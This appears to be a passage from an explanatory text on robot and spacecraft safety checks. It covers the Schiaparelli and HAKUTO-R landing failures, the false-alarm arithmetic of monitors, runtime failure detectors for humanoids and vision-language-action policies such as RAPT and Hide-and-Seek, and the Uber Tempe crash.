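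This version would raise a false alarm if the robot leaned heavily on a table with its hands. It also depends on a good measurement of load. Payne, Hagen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Momentum Observer Contact Estimation for Bipedal Robots* that methods based on joint torque usually treat the trunk as steady and the legs as light, but many two-legged robots have heavy legs. In the robot they used, a cross between a humanoid and an exoskeleton, the legs make up nearly half the mass. The torque that swings such a leg through the air may be mistaken for a force on the foot, so thrashing might itself cause a robot to pass the check.

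Better torque sensors remove part of the problem. Grinberg and Ding (2025), in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor*, measure the torque at each joint directly instead of inferring it from the motor current, which requires a model of friction. Combined with a force sensor at the hip, these sensors can also locate a contact along the leg, so software could distinguish a foot on the floor from a shin caught in a frame. Grinberg and Ding tested the method on a simulated leg and on a real arm with two joints, where they located contacts to within a centimetre.

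Deliberate suspended testing is a harder case, because the robot is hanging and is supposed to move. Engineers test joints this way, and the H1's start-up procedure begins on a frame. An override switch would solve the problem until somebody forgot to switch it back. It is safer to give each mode its own conditions, as in this example with illustrative limits:

| Mode | Condition for starting | Condition while running |
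|---|---|---|
| Walking | Feet carry at least 80% of the weight, trunk still | Average load stays above 80% |
| Jumping | As for walking | Free flight ends within 0.5 s |
| Suspended test | Feet carry less than 5% of the weight | Joint torques and speeds stay very low |

With these conditions, the robot refuses to start if the operator selects the wrong mode. Walking will not start while the robot hangs from a crane, and the suspended test will not start on the floor, where its weak torques could not hold the robot up. An engineer can still see what the walking policy commands in the air by running it in the suspended mode, where the torque is too low to throw the apparatus about. On Liv's account, REK's robot would have failed the condition for walking before any motor moved.

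### Schiaparelli: a correct alarm and a missing check

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on 19 October 2016, although one of the lander's consistency checks correctly detected a problem. Tolker-Nielsen (2017) sets out the inquiry's findings in *ExoMars 2016*.

When the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, the lander swung beneath it faster than its gyroscope could measure. The gyroscope's limit was about 187.5 degrees a second, and Aboudan and colleagues estimate that it stayed at that limit for one second. During this time the sensor unit sent a saturation flag. As long as the flag was set, the software calculated as if the lander were turning constantly at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. This made the software's estimate of the lander's attitude (the direction in which it points) wrong by about 165 degrees, which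 meant the lander was almost upside down according to the software.

The engineers believed the flag would last only 15 milliseconds. At 187.5 degrees a second, that would have added less than 3 degrees, and Tolker-Nielsen thinks the landing would then probably have succeeded. Nobody had measured the duration when the unit was delivered. The designers also did not plan for saturation, because they expected slower rotation, although their simulations had already produced rates above 150 degrees a second. When JPL later simulated the parachute in more detail, the rotation rate exceeded the gyroscope's limit in a significant number of runs.

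The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally. Its radar came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn that distance into an altitude, the software needed the attitude. If s is the distance along the radar beam and α the angle between the beam and the vertical, the altitude is

h = s × cos α

About eight seconds before the software switched to its final landing mode, the radar measured 4,764 m, and Aboudan and colleagues reconstruct a tilt of 4.9 degrees. This gives

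h = 4,764 × cos 4.9° ≈ 4,747 m

which is within 10 m of the altitude they obtain from all four radar beams. With an angle of 165 degrees instead, to represent the error in the estimate, the same distance gives

h = 4,764 × cos 165° ≈ −4,602 m

The cosine of any angle above 90 degrees is negative, so good radar data placed the lander more than four kilometres underground.

The software compared the radar with the inertial sensors, using the changes in velocity and altitude derived from each. The comparison failed for more than five seconds, as it should have. But the designers had considered only a faulty radar as the cause of such a failure, and the software had no check for an error in its attitude estimate. Because landing without radar was impossible, they had programmed the software to use the radar anyway after five seconds.

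The lander then released its parachute because the negative altitude was below the release height. The thrusters started, and the software was to stop them when the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a limit. The attitude error turns a true height of 3.7 km into about −3.6 km, which gives an energy of about −13,000 joules per kilogram in Martian gravity. A speed of 100 m/s adds only 5,000, so the total was far below any sensible limit. The thrusters fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), and the lander fell the remaining 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 540 km/h.

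The lander lacked the simplest available check, a range check that rejects altitudes below zero. Tolker-Nielsen recommends this check and several others. A rate check would have caught the altitude changing from 3.7 km to a negative value within a second. An attitude check could have used the radar echoes, since an upside-down lander points its radar at the sky and should receive no echo from the ground.

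Even after detecting the error, the software would still have needed a correct attitude to land. The inquiry board believed that a landing might have been possible with the equipment on board if the designers had also programmed back-up modes.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1: a true reading rejected

ispace, a Japanese company, lost its first lunar lander in April 2023 because a check rejected correct data. As ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) explains, the lander was flying towards a site inside a crater when it crossed the rim. The ground below fell away by about 3 km, and the measured altitude rose accordingly. A filter in the software compared each measurement with the software's own estimate and rejected any that differed too much. It attributed the jump to a faulty sensor and blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on.

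SpaceNews reports that the altitude calculated from the inertial sensors had converged with the laser rangefinder's readings, and the two agreed until the lander reached the rim. Afterwards the lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for the last moments before touchdown, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 km up. ispace's account does not explain the other 2 km of the error. At 1 m/s, the rest of the descent would have taken about 83 minutes, but the lander ran out of fuel and fell. A 5 km fall in lunar gravity ends at √(2 × 1.62 × 5,000), or about 127 m/s, which is consistent with SpaceNews' figure of more than 100 m/s.

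ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, told reporters that the company included the filter "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". The fear was reasonable, because ispace's second lander also crashed, in June 2025, and this time the rangefinder was at fault. ispace (2025) found that valid measurements had arrived too late for the lander to brake, probably because the instrument had deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. Company officials said the software changes made after the first crash had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025).

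The residual test shows why software cannot distinguish these cases from a single jump. Suppose a lander's predicted altitude is 5,000 m with a standard deviation of 100 m, and its rangefinder, with a standard deviation of 50 m, reads 8,000 m. Then

ν = 8,000 − 5,000 = 3,000 m

S = 100² + 50² = 12,500 m²

ν²/S = 9,000,000 / 12,500 = 720

The threshold is 6.63, so chance is not a credible explanation for a value of 720. But the value is the same whether the sensor has failed and the lander is at 5,000 m, or the sensor works and the ground has dropped away by 3,000 m. Swapping z and ẑ only changes the sign of ν, and squaring removes the sign. The test therefore shows how seriously the measurement and the prediction disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

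To decide that, designers need to know which error is more likely at that place and time. ispace originally planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. Above a plain, a sudden jump of 3 km almost certainly means the sensor has failed, so rejecting the reading would have been correct. On the route across the rim, a working sensor would inevitably show a jump. The change of landing site had made the filter's assumption false, although nobody had changed the code. Mehta (2023), in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that ispace chose the new site only a month before launch, and that its extensive simulations had covered the old one.

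A more tolerant threshold might have prevented the crash. Suppose the designers allow for unknown terrain by adding a standard deviation of 1,500 m to the prediction. S rises to 2,262,500, ν²/S falls to about 4, and the lander accepts the reading. But it would also accept faulty readings that were wrong by up to about 3,900 m, which is too large an error for a lander close to the ground. A terrain map of the route would help more, because the software could then predict the jump and keep a strict threshold.

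### Do more checks make a robot safer?

Schiaparelli's crash suggests that more checks make a robot safer, since comparing the altitude estimate with zero would have exposed the error. HAKUTO-R Mission 1, however, would have been better off without its filter. Another check helps only if its own assumptions hold, and it adds false alarms. If a robot runs ten independent tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the probability that at least one gives a false alarm on a given reading is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. At 50 readings a second, almost five readings would trigger a false alarm every second. To keep the total rate at 1 per cent, the designers have to make each test about ten times less likely to give a false alarm, and each test then misses more faults.

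Adding sensors does not necessarily help, because they may fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two sensors fails in one descent out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in one descent out of a million. If 5 per cent of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both, both fail in at least 0.05 × 0.001 of descents, or one in 20,000, which is fifty times as often. A third sensor of the same type would not remove the shared cause.

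Schiaparelli had only one inertial unit. A second one of the same type would have swung with the lander, reached the same limit at the same moment, and given the same false rotation. The radar and the inertial sensors looked like separate sources of altitude, but the software used the attitude from the gyroscope to convert the radar's distances to altitude, so a single error affected both. Walking robots can have the same weakness. If software computes both the load on the feet and the speed of the trunk from the same joint sensors, one miscalibrated sensor distorts both.

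Slow errors can stay below the threshold indefinitely. A residual test compares each reading with a prediction that earlier readings have helped to correct, so the prediction follows a drifting sensor. Take a parked driverless car whose software moves its position estimate one tenth of the way towards each new reading. If the position sensor drifts by 2 mm per reading, the residual settles at 2 / 0.1 = 20 mm, where each correction equals the drift. If residuals have a standard deviation of 50 mm when the sensor works correctly, this shift raises the share of readings that fail the test from 1 per cent to only 1.6 per cent. At 50 readings a second, the car's estimated position moves by 10 cm a second, or 6 m in a minute.

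The designers can look for a lasting bias by averaging residuals. Over 100 readings, or two seconds, the standard deviation of the average is 5 mm if the errors are independent, so a bias of 20 mm stands out. An attacker who knows the test and can feed false positions to the car can slow the drift tenfold. The bias is then 2 mm, too small to distinguish from the noise in the average, but the estimate still moves by 60 cm in a minute. A longer average would detect this bias too, but the car would use the false position for longer before it was detected.

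### Settling a disagreement

These errors don't justify leaving checks out, but designers have to decide in advance how the software will find out whether the check or the data it rejected is wrong.

One way to settle a disagreement between two sources is to consult a third that does not share their weaknesses. Schiaparelli carried such a source, a radar with four beams pointing in different directions. Over flat ground, the four distances determine the lander's tilt without a gyroscope. Aboudan and colleagues did this calculation after the crash and obtained tilts of 20.5 degrees and, ten seconds later, 4.9 degrees, both far from upside down. The lander's accelerometers sat away from its centre of gravity, so they also registered rotation, and the inquiry used them to confirm that the gyroscope had been working properly. A third source has its own assumptions. The radar calculation needs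 flat ground, which Schiaparelli had beneath it, and would give a false tilt over a crater rim.

Designers can also let a rejected sensor back in once there is good evidence that it works. After the jump at the rim, the rangefinder on HAKUTO-R Mission 1 went on measuring the altitude correctly. The software could have compared how fast those readings fell with the speed of descent from the inertial sensors, and accepted the rangefinder again once the two had agreed for several seconds. This check would not catch every fault, because a sensor that always reads 3 km too high also shows the right rate of descent. But there was also evidence against the software's altitude estimate, which had reached zero while the lander was still descending.

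Software has to have such evidence before it readmits a rejected sensor, and elapsed time alone is not enough. Schiaparelli's software accepted the radar after five seconds of disagreement only because a time limit had expired. The radar happened to be right, but the software had not used those five seconds to check the attitude estimate that it then combined with the radar data.

A third option is to keep both explanations open until more readings arrive. Suppose that after the jump, the lander's software calculates odds of 9 to 1 that the sensor has failed. Over the next few seconds, the readings fall smoothly at the expected rate. If a working sensor is ten times as likely as a failed one to produce that pattern, the odds of failure change to 9 to 10. A second, equally informative stretch of readings makes them 9 to 100, which means the probability that the sensor works is now 92 per cent.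 Until then, the software should, if possible, issue commands that are acceptable under both explanations. Such commands may not exist for long, though. Braking early is the cautious choice if the ground might be close, but it used up the lander's fuel.

Payne and colleagues apply this idea to walking robots. Their software runs two models in parallel, one assuming that the left foot is planted on the ground and the other that the right foot is. Each model calculates the outside forces that would explain the measured movement. If only the left foot is down, the left-foot model calculates almost none. If both models calculate large forces, the robot is probably standing on both feet. But if the feet are also moving relative to each other, one has probably lifted off. The software updates the probabilities of "left", "right" and "both" at each step and uses the most likely one, even if its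 probability is below 50 per cent. It identified the contact correctly up to 98.44 per cent of the time in a low-noise simulation, but only 77.12 per cent of the time on data from the real robot.

This method can only choose among the explanations its designers listed, and they did not list a robot with no foot on the ground. If the robot hung motionless from a crane, its feet would not move relative to each other, and both models would fit only with large outside forces, because in each model a planted foot carries the weight. The software would probably classify the robot as standing on both feet. Engineers would have to add a model for a suspended robot before using the method to decide whether the robot may start walking.

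## Monitoring whether a controller is still within its limits

A robot can pass every plausibility check and still be in a situation that its controller cannot handle. Suppose someone straps a 10 kg crate to the H1's back. The robot's joint angles, speeds and forces may all stay within range and agree with one another, but the walking policy was trained to balance a robot without a crate, and its corrections may now be too weak. To detect this, software has to check whether current conditions still match those for which engineers designed or trained the controller. A monitor is a component that checks another component in this way while it runs and signals when a condition fails.

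Controllers need a separate monitor because they usually give no warning when they are outside their limits. A learned policy turns any input into motor commands, even input unlike anything in its training, and the commands look as definite as usual. Engineers call it silent failure when software acts on a wrong representation of the world without any sign of a problem. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their own laboratory in which a humanoid carried a load whose distribution its training had not covered, and its policy commanded a fast movement that almost made the robot hit itself. Hand-written software can fail silently too. The HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander slowed down for touchdown as planned while it was still about 5 km above the ground.

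### Scoring the designers' assumptions

The most direct kind of monitor tests the programmed assumptions one by one. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues introduced a method for doing this, assumption-alignment tracking, in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*. Cao, Gautam and colleagues developed it further and tried it on a real robot arm in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*. The method forecasts whether the robot will complete its task in time, which measures competence. To assess safety, an engineer would have to forecast something else, such as the number of collisions.

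The designers begin by listing what the robot's decision algorithms take for granted, and they write a checker for each item. One of the test robots was a simulated vehicle that had to find its way to a charger using a camera overhead. Its checkers tested, among other things, whether the camera image was up to date, whether the vehicle drove straight when commanded to, and whether the map stayed consistent from one image to the next. Each checker produces a score v at every time step, which the software smooths:

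f(now) = 0.3 × f(before) + 0.7 × v(now)

If 0 means the assumption holds and 1 means it is violated, a lasting violation raises the smoothed score to 0.7, then 0.91, then 0.97. A single bad image raises it only briefly.

Nobody can list every assumption, so Cao and colleagues add progress checkers, which measure values such as the robot's average speed and the share of the distance it has covered. If something unforeseen delays the robot, these values will eventually show it.

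To turn the scores into a forecast, the software searches its records of earlier runs for the moments with the most similar scores. For each such moment it has a factor η, the time the robot actually needed for the rest of that run divided by the time it had planned. The forecast for the current run is

T = t + C × η

where t is the time elapsed and C the time that the rest of the task should take if every assumption holds. Suppose 60 seconds have passed, the plan needs another 100, and the deadline is 220 seconds. The software finds four similar moments with factors of 1.0, 1.2, 2.5 and 3.0, and weights them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 by similarity. They predict total times of 160, 180, 310 and 360 seconds. Only 160 and 180 meet the deadline, so the forecast probability of success is 0.4 + 0.3, or 70 per cent.

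Cao and colleagues ran the simulated vehicle 41 times in each of four mazes, with varying amounts of camera noise, image distortion and wheel trouble. The more violations the checkers reported, the longer the vehicle took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They also had a Sawyer arm, a seven-jointed industrial robot, arrange nine blocks on a table within 300 seconds. After 30 training runs, the forecasts separated successes from failures in another 30 runs, much earlier with the assumption checkers than with the progress checkers. When they changed the camera's hue and brightness 54 seconds into a run, the forecast probability of success fell quickly.

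The method's forecasts were sometimes wrong. In one simulation, the experimenters damaged a wheel so badly that the vehicle drove in circles. The checkers reported the violations, but the software kept forecasting success for a long time because the damage was about twice as severe as any in its records and the most similar earlier runs had succeeded. In another test, a person moved each block away just before the arm could grasp it. A checker for unexpected movement on the table should have caught this but did not work as specified, so the forecast based on assumptions alone remained optimistic. With the progress checkers included, the combined forecast predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds.

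Monitoring code takes considerable effort to write. For the simulated vehicle, it ran to more than 2,700 lines, against about 1,100 for the algorithms it monitored. Some of this effort may be unnecessary, since the checkers for the camera alone predicted success nearly as well as the full set. But some checkers are hard to write. Cao and colleagues did not attempt one for the calibration of the arm's camera, although every position the arm reached for depended on that calibration.

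### Learning what normal operation looks like

In out-of-distribution detection, the software learns what the robot's readings look like in normal operation and reports anything too different, so designers don't have to list their assumptions. A simple version extends the residual test to many values at once by measuring how far they lie from their average in the training data, relative to their normal spread. Another version trains several networks on the same data and treats disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliar input. Munn and colleagues object that the networks may all give the same wrong answer when the surroundings change, and that running several of them takes too much computing power for a robot in motion.

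The monitor RAPT learns to reconstruct normal readings and reports an anomaly when it reconstructs a reading poorly. It runs alongside a humanoid robot's policy and checks a new set of readings 50 times a second.

1. **Recording.** A trained policy performs its task many times in simulation, and the software records about 140 channels from the robot's own body, such as joint positions and speeds.
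2. **Training.** A neural network receives these readings with a little noise added, combines them with a memory of recent readings, and compresses the result. From this it has to reconstruct the original readings. The noise and the compression stop it from merely copying its input. For each channel the network produces an expected value μ and a variance σ², which expresses how much that channel normally varies at this point in the movement.
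3. **Error per channel.** When the robot runs, the software compares each reading o with the network's output. Apart from a constant, the error is

ℓ = (o − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ

4. **Calibration.** A real robot always differs somewhat from the simulation in its friction, delays and sensor noise. With thresholds taken from the simulation, it would raise false alarms constantly. The operators therefore run the policy briefly on the real robot under normal conditions, and the software records the largest error in each channel and the largest average error over all channels.
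5. **Thresholds.** The monitor raises an alarm if any single channel exceeds its recorded maximum by more than five standard deviations, or if the average over all channels exceeds its maximum by more than three.

The error formula weighs the same deviation differently depending on the situation. Suppose a knee turns 0.5 radians a second faster than expected. In mid-stride, where σ might be 0.5, the error is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.2. When the robot is standing still, with a σ of 0.1, the error is 12.5 + ln 0.1, or about 10.2.

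The two thresholds detect different faults. If the error in one of 140 channels rises by 14, the average rises by only 0.1, so a single failing joint could go unnoticed in the average. The average is the better indicator when something like a slippery floor disturbs every channel a little, which may not push any channel over its limit. If designers could use only one test, the single-channel test would be better. When Munn and colleagues compared 48 variants of the network, those that used the largest channel error scored about 14 percentage points higher, on average, than those that used the mean.

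RAPT also includes an ordinary range check. On the real robot, this check raises an alarm when a reading is outside its normal range by more than a fifth of that range's width. All the tests together take about 1.6 milliseconds, and readings are 20 milliseconds apart.

The calibration step assumes that the robot is operating normally while the software records. If a joint is already worn, its errors raise the threshold for that joint. An operator who calibrated a robot while it hung from a crane would set the thresholds so that hanging counted as normal.

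### How well RAPT works on a real humanoid

In simulation, RAPT detected about 72 per cent of the anomalies when its thresholds were set so that 0.5 per cent of normal episodes raised a false alarm. Munn and colleagues then tested it in 78 runs of a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. An anomaly occurred in 63 runs, and RAPT detected 56 of them (89 per cent) with its range check and 54 without it. Three older detectors each detected between 16 and 18, and one of them raised false alarms in 9 of the 15 normal runs.

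RAPT raised one false alarm in those 15 runs, during a ten-minute run that the testers had deliberately made difficult. That is a rate of 6.7 per cent, but with so few runs the 95 per cent confidence interval extends from 0.2 to 32 per cent. The hardware test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the 0.5 per cent rate from the simulation.

The detection rate also depends on which anomalies the testers choose. Munn and colleagues compared RAPT with another method that needs a longer series of readings. They could use only 24 of the anomalous runs for this comparison, because a safety stop had cut many of the others short. RAPT missed six of these 24 anomalies, and since it missed seven overall, it must have missed only one of the other 39. Anomalies that quickly bring a robot to a stop are probably easier to detect than those that don't. Munn and colleagues do not report in the main text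 which types of anomaly RAPT missed or how long its alarms took, but they acknowledge that cautious thresholds delay detection.

The trials described include pushes, unexpected loads, changes of terrain, obstacles and stumbles, but none involves a robot hanging from a crane. RAPT would probably have detected the thrashing in REK's test, since limbs without ground contact move unusually fast and the range check covers joint speeds. But the limbs would already have been moving by then, whereas a precondition that the feet must carry the robot's weight would have prevented the policy from starting.

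An alarm alone does not help a technician much, so RAPT also calculates which channels contributed most to the error over the previous four seconds. A language model then matches this pattern to one of 21 types of fault. It identified the correct type in 12 of 16 real failures, and in 14 when it also received a camera image. During development, RAPT flagged wrist motors whose control settings were too weak, a fault that the range check had missed.

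### Failure detectors for policies driven by vision and language

RAPT uses only readings from the robot's body, so it would not detect that a carrot meant for a bowl had landed beside it. This matters for vision-language-action models, policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and produce the movements of an arm. They can attempt many tasks but often fail. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenVLA, a widely used model, completed only 51 per cent of its tasks in tests.

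Sentinel, first published in 2024, is a forerunner of current detectors for such policies. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes its two parts, which run in parallel. One checks for erratic behaviour by testing whether successive plans agree. Suppose a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight, and then plans 16 more. The last eight movements of the old plan and the first eight of the new one cover the same period. A policy may have several valid options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, so Sentinel compares the whole range of plans the policy might produce at each point. It adds up the differences during the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold calibrated on successful runs.

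A policy can also fail while behaving consistently, for instance by stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's other part therefore gives a video of the run to a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images, and asks whether the robot is making progress. This check is slower, but Agia argues that detecting a stalled robot is less urgent than detecting an erratic one. Together the two parts detected more than 97 per cent of failures in simulated and real tasks, without needing examples of failure beforehand.

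Hide-and-Seek, a detector from Park and colleagues, monitors the internal values that the policy's network uses to compute the next movement. It learns from recorded runs labelled only "succeeded" or "failed". These labels are imprecise, because an arm that drops a carrot at the bowl may have picked it up correctly. SAFE, a detector from 2025, applies the label to every moment of the run and so treats many correct movements as failures. Hide-and-Seek instead learns to score each moment so that the highest score in a failed run exceeds the highest score in a successful one. It also learns to keep the score low before its sharpest rise and high afterwards, which makes the alarm more likely to coincide with the mistake.

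Park and colleagues tested these detectors with OpenVLA in simulation. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

| Detector | Signal | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Values inside the policy's network | 67.0% | 51.3% |
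| Sentinel's consistency test | Agreement between successive plans | 66.5% | 62.4% |
| SAFE, better of two versions | Values inside the policy's network | 82.3% | 77.5% |
| Hide-and-Seek | Values inside the policy's network | 85.2% | 83.4% |

The out-of-distribution detector in the top row did little better than guessing on new tasks, where everything is unfamiliar whether or not the robot succeeds. The low figures for the consistency test do not contradict Agia's 97 per cent, because Park and colleagues tested only one of Sentinel's two parts, on other policies, and had to adapt it for OpenVLA, which plans one movement at a time. But the test did no better with π0, which plans several movements ahead, so it may not work as well on policies other than those Agia designed it for.

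Hide-and-Seek also did well on a real arm, scoring 91 per cent on new cube tasks and 97 per cent on new kitchen tasks, compared with 80 and 88 per cent for SAFE. SAFE was slightly better on the cube tasks used in training.

The largest difference is in speed. Hide-and-Seek needs about a thousandth of a second per step. A vision-language model that judged the camera images took 2.3 seconds, during which an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels almost 60 cm. The vision-language model was also less accurate, with a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent against 84 per cent for Hide-and-Seek. Hide-and-Seek's alarms can still come late. On a measure that gives less credit for late detection, its score drops from 83 to 66 per cent on new tasks with OpenVLA.

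These results also come with many false alarms. Park and colleagues set the thresholds to allow an alarm in 15, 20 or 25 per cent of successful runs, then averaged the results. Their method guarantees that the false alarm rate will stay within the chosen limit only if new runs are statistically similar to the calibration runs, which is not the case once a robot has left its familiar conditions.

### One real alarm in eight

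Whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on how rare real anomalies are. Suppose a robot completes 100,000 episodes, and one in 1,000 contains a real anomaly. If its monitor works as well as RAPT did in simulation, it detects 72 of the 100 anomalies. It also raises a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of the 99,900 normal episodes, which is about 500 times. The probability that an alarm is real is then

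72 / (72 + 500) ≈ 0.126

or about one in eight. If one episode in 100 were anomalous, 59 per cent of the alarms would be real. With one in 10,000, only 1.4 per cent would be. The better a robot works, the less an alarm means.

Laboratory tests tend to hide this, because experimenters provoke anomalies on purpose. In the hardware test of RAPT, 56 of the 57 alarms were real, but four out of five runs were anomalous. Park and colleagues can tolerate so many false alarms for the same reason. If a policy fails in half its runs, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the failures and raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of successful runs, four out of five of its alarms are correct. If the policy failed once in 1,000 runs, about one in 250 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

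An operator supervising 20 robots that run five-minute episodes without a break would get an alarm about every 44 minutes and a real one about every six hours, and so would have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false. The operator may restart the robot after a quick glance, ask for a more tolerant threshold, or switch the monitor off. These reactions are a prediction, because the experiments with RAPT and Hide-and-Seek measured only detection, but designers have chosen in advance to disregard a warning. Schiaparelli's software detected a real contradiction and, as programmed, carried on after five seconds.

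A monitor can be worth having even if only one in eight of its alarms is real. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if the accident prevented would be more than seven times as bad as a needless stop. This is almost always true for an arm that can pause for a minute without harm, but it may not be for a humanoid that may fall over when its policy stops.

Designers can also test each alarm a second time. If another check confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms and only 10 per cent of the false ones, about 65 real and 50 false alarms remain, so more than half are real, but seven more anomalies are missed. This works only if the second check does not fail in the same cases as the monitor, and a check that uses the same joint sensors probably would. RAPT alone would reach a similar proportion only if its false-alarm rate fell from 0.5 to below 0.07 per cent without it detecting fewer anomalies.

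### Unfamiliar or dangerous

When an explicit checker raises an alarm such as "The feet carry less than 80 per cent of the weight", an operator can see what is wrong and what to do about it. An engineer can also test the rule before the robot goes into service. However, an explicit checker covers only what someone thought of. In one of Cao and colleagues' simulated mazes, none of the assumption checkers tested whether the robot kept clear of the walls. When the robot began to hit them, the forecast based on assumptions took about seven steps to respond, whereas the forecast based on progress checkers, one of which counted collisions, fell sharply.

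Learned monitors can react to faults that nobody listed in advance, as RAPT did with the wrist motors. But a monitor trained on normal operation measures how unusual a situation is, which is a poor indicator of danger. A robot walking on thick carpet for the first time may trigger an alarm even though it is stable. The filter on HAKUTO-R Mission 1 made a similar mistake at the crater rim. Detectors like Hide-and-Seek avoid part of this problem by learning from failures, but they need recordings of those failures, and hardly anyone can or should collect them for serious accidents.

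Combining the two kinds of monitor helps modestly. On the real robot, the range check added two detections to RAPT's 54. A sensible design lets explicit checks block a movement when a condition known to be essential is false, and lets a learned monitor trigger a milder response, such as a lower speed, while an operator or another check investigates.

Neither kind of monitor would necessarily have saved the worker who died in the robot cell in 2018. The arm's joint readings would have looked normal until the arm struck. An explicit checker could have prevented the movement only if someone had listed "nobody is in the pod" as an assumption and installed a sensor to test it.

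## Context awareness and common sense

A robot needs context awareness and common sense to stop its arm when a worker is underneath, as in the robot cell in 2018. Context awareness is the ability to detect the features of a situation that change which action is safe. Common sense is the general knowledge that explains why those features matter, for example that a descending arm injures whoever is below it.

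S(x), the set of commands that are safe in state x, makes the difference precise. Let c be one feature of the state, such as whether a person is in the pod, and let y be everything else. The feature matters if

S(y, c = 0) ≠ S(y, c = 1)

A robot is aware of this part of its context if its estimate x̂ contains a correct value for c. It has the relevant common sense if its software can work out that the two sets differ, even though no designer specified this for the case at hand. Each ability is of little use without the other, because a rule about the pod needs a sensor to test it, and a camera that detects the person will not stop the arm if the software treats people as irrelevant.

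### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, 116 m from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's experimental software was driving the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, at about 70 km/h. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained a detailed record of what the software computed in the last seconds before the crash.

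The sensors worked. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 m away, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The car was also within the limits Uber had set for its tests, which allowed it to drive mapped routes in the dark, on dry roads, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a learned component can have gaps in its training even within the conditions its designers approved, such as a rare traffic sign that appears in too few training images. A monitor that tested only whether the car had left its approved conditions would not have raised an alarm in Tempe.

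The software sorted every object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then assigned a goal typical of the class and predicted a path from the goal and the object's earlier positions. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of following the lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes two exceptions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as standing still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no goal. The software could still predict that they would cross if it measured their speed while classifying them continuously as pedestrians, but it never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

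It also kept changing her class, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate a speed, because that takes two positions p, measured a time Δt apart:

v = (p(now) − p(before)) / Δt

predicted position after τ seconds = p(now) + v × τ

Suppose a woman is 5.6 m to the left of a car's path and was 7 m away a second ago. The software calculates that she is approaching at 1.4 m/s and will be in front of the car in four seconds. If it has discarded the earlier position, it can't calculate her speed and predicts that she will stay 5.6 m away.

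The record shows this happening repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
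| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds the software had a short history, but it also had a goal for the object, and both times it predicted movement along the lane, as is usual for vehicles and bicycles. The design lacked the everyday knowledge that people cross roads where they are not supposed to, and that an object stays the same object when an observer changes his mind about what it is.

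By the time the software predicted a collision, the car could no longer stop in time within Uber's braking limits. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and let the deceleration increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 20 m/s, the car would need 1.4 seconds and 26 m to reach full braking, and another 16 m to stop. It was 42 m from the woman a little over two seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 m away, and stopping would have required braking at more than 8 m/s² from the first instant.

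The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had programmed this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Its design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of a collision it could not prevent. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. The NTSB concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

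Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's past positions when its classification changes, considers that pedestrians may cross anywhere, and brakes without the pause. The company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to Uber, it recognised a pedestrian on a collision course 88 m away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The result suggests the sensor data were good enough. It is weaker evidence of how the new software would handle another unusual pedestrian, because Uber ran the test itself and knew the case in advance.

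### Lamps, cloths and full containers

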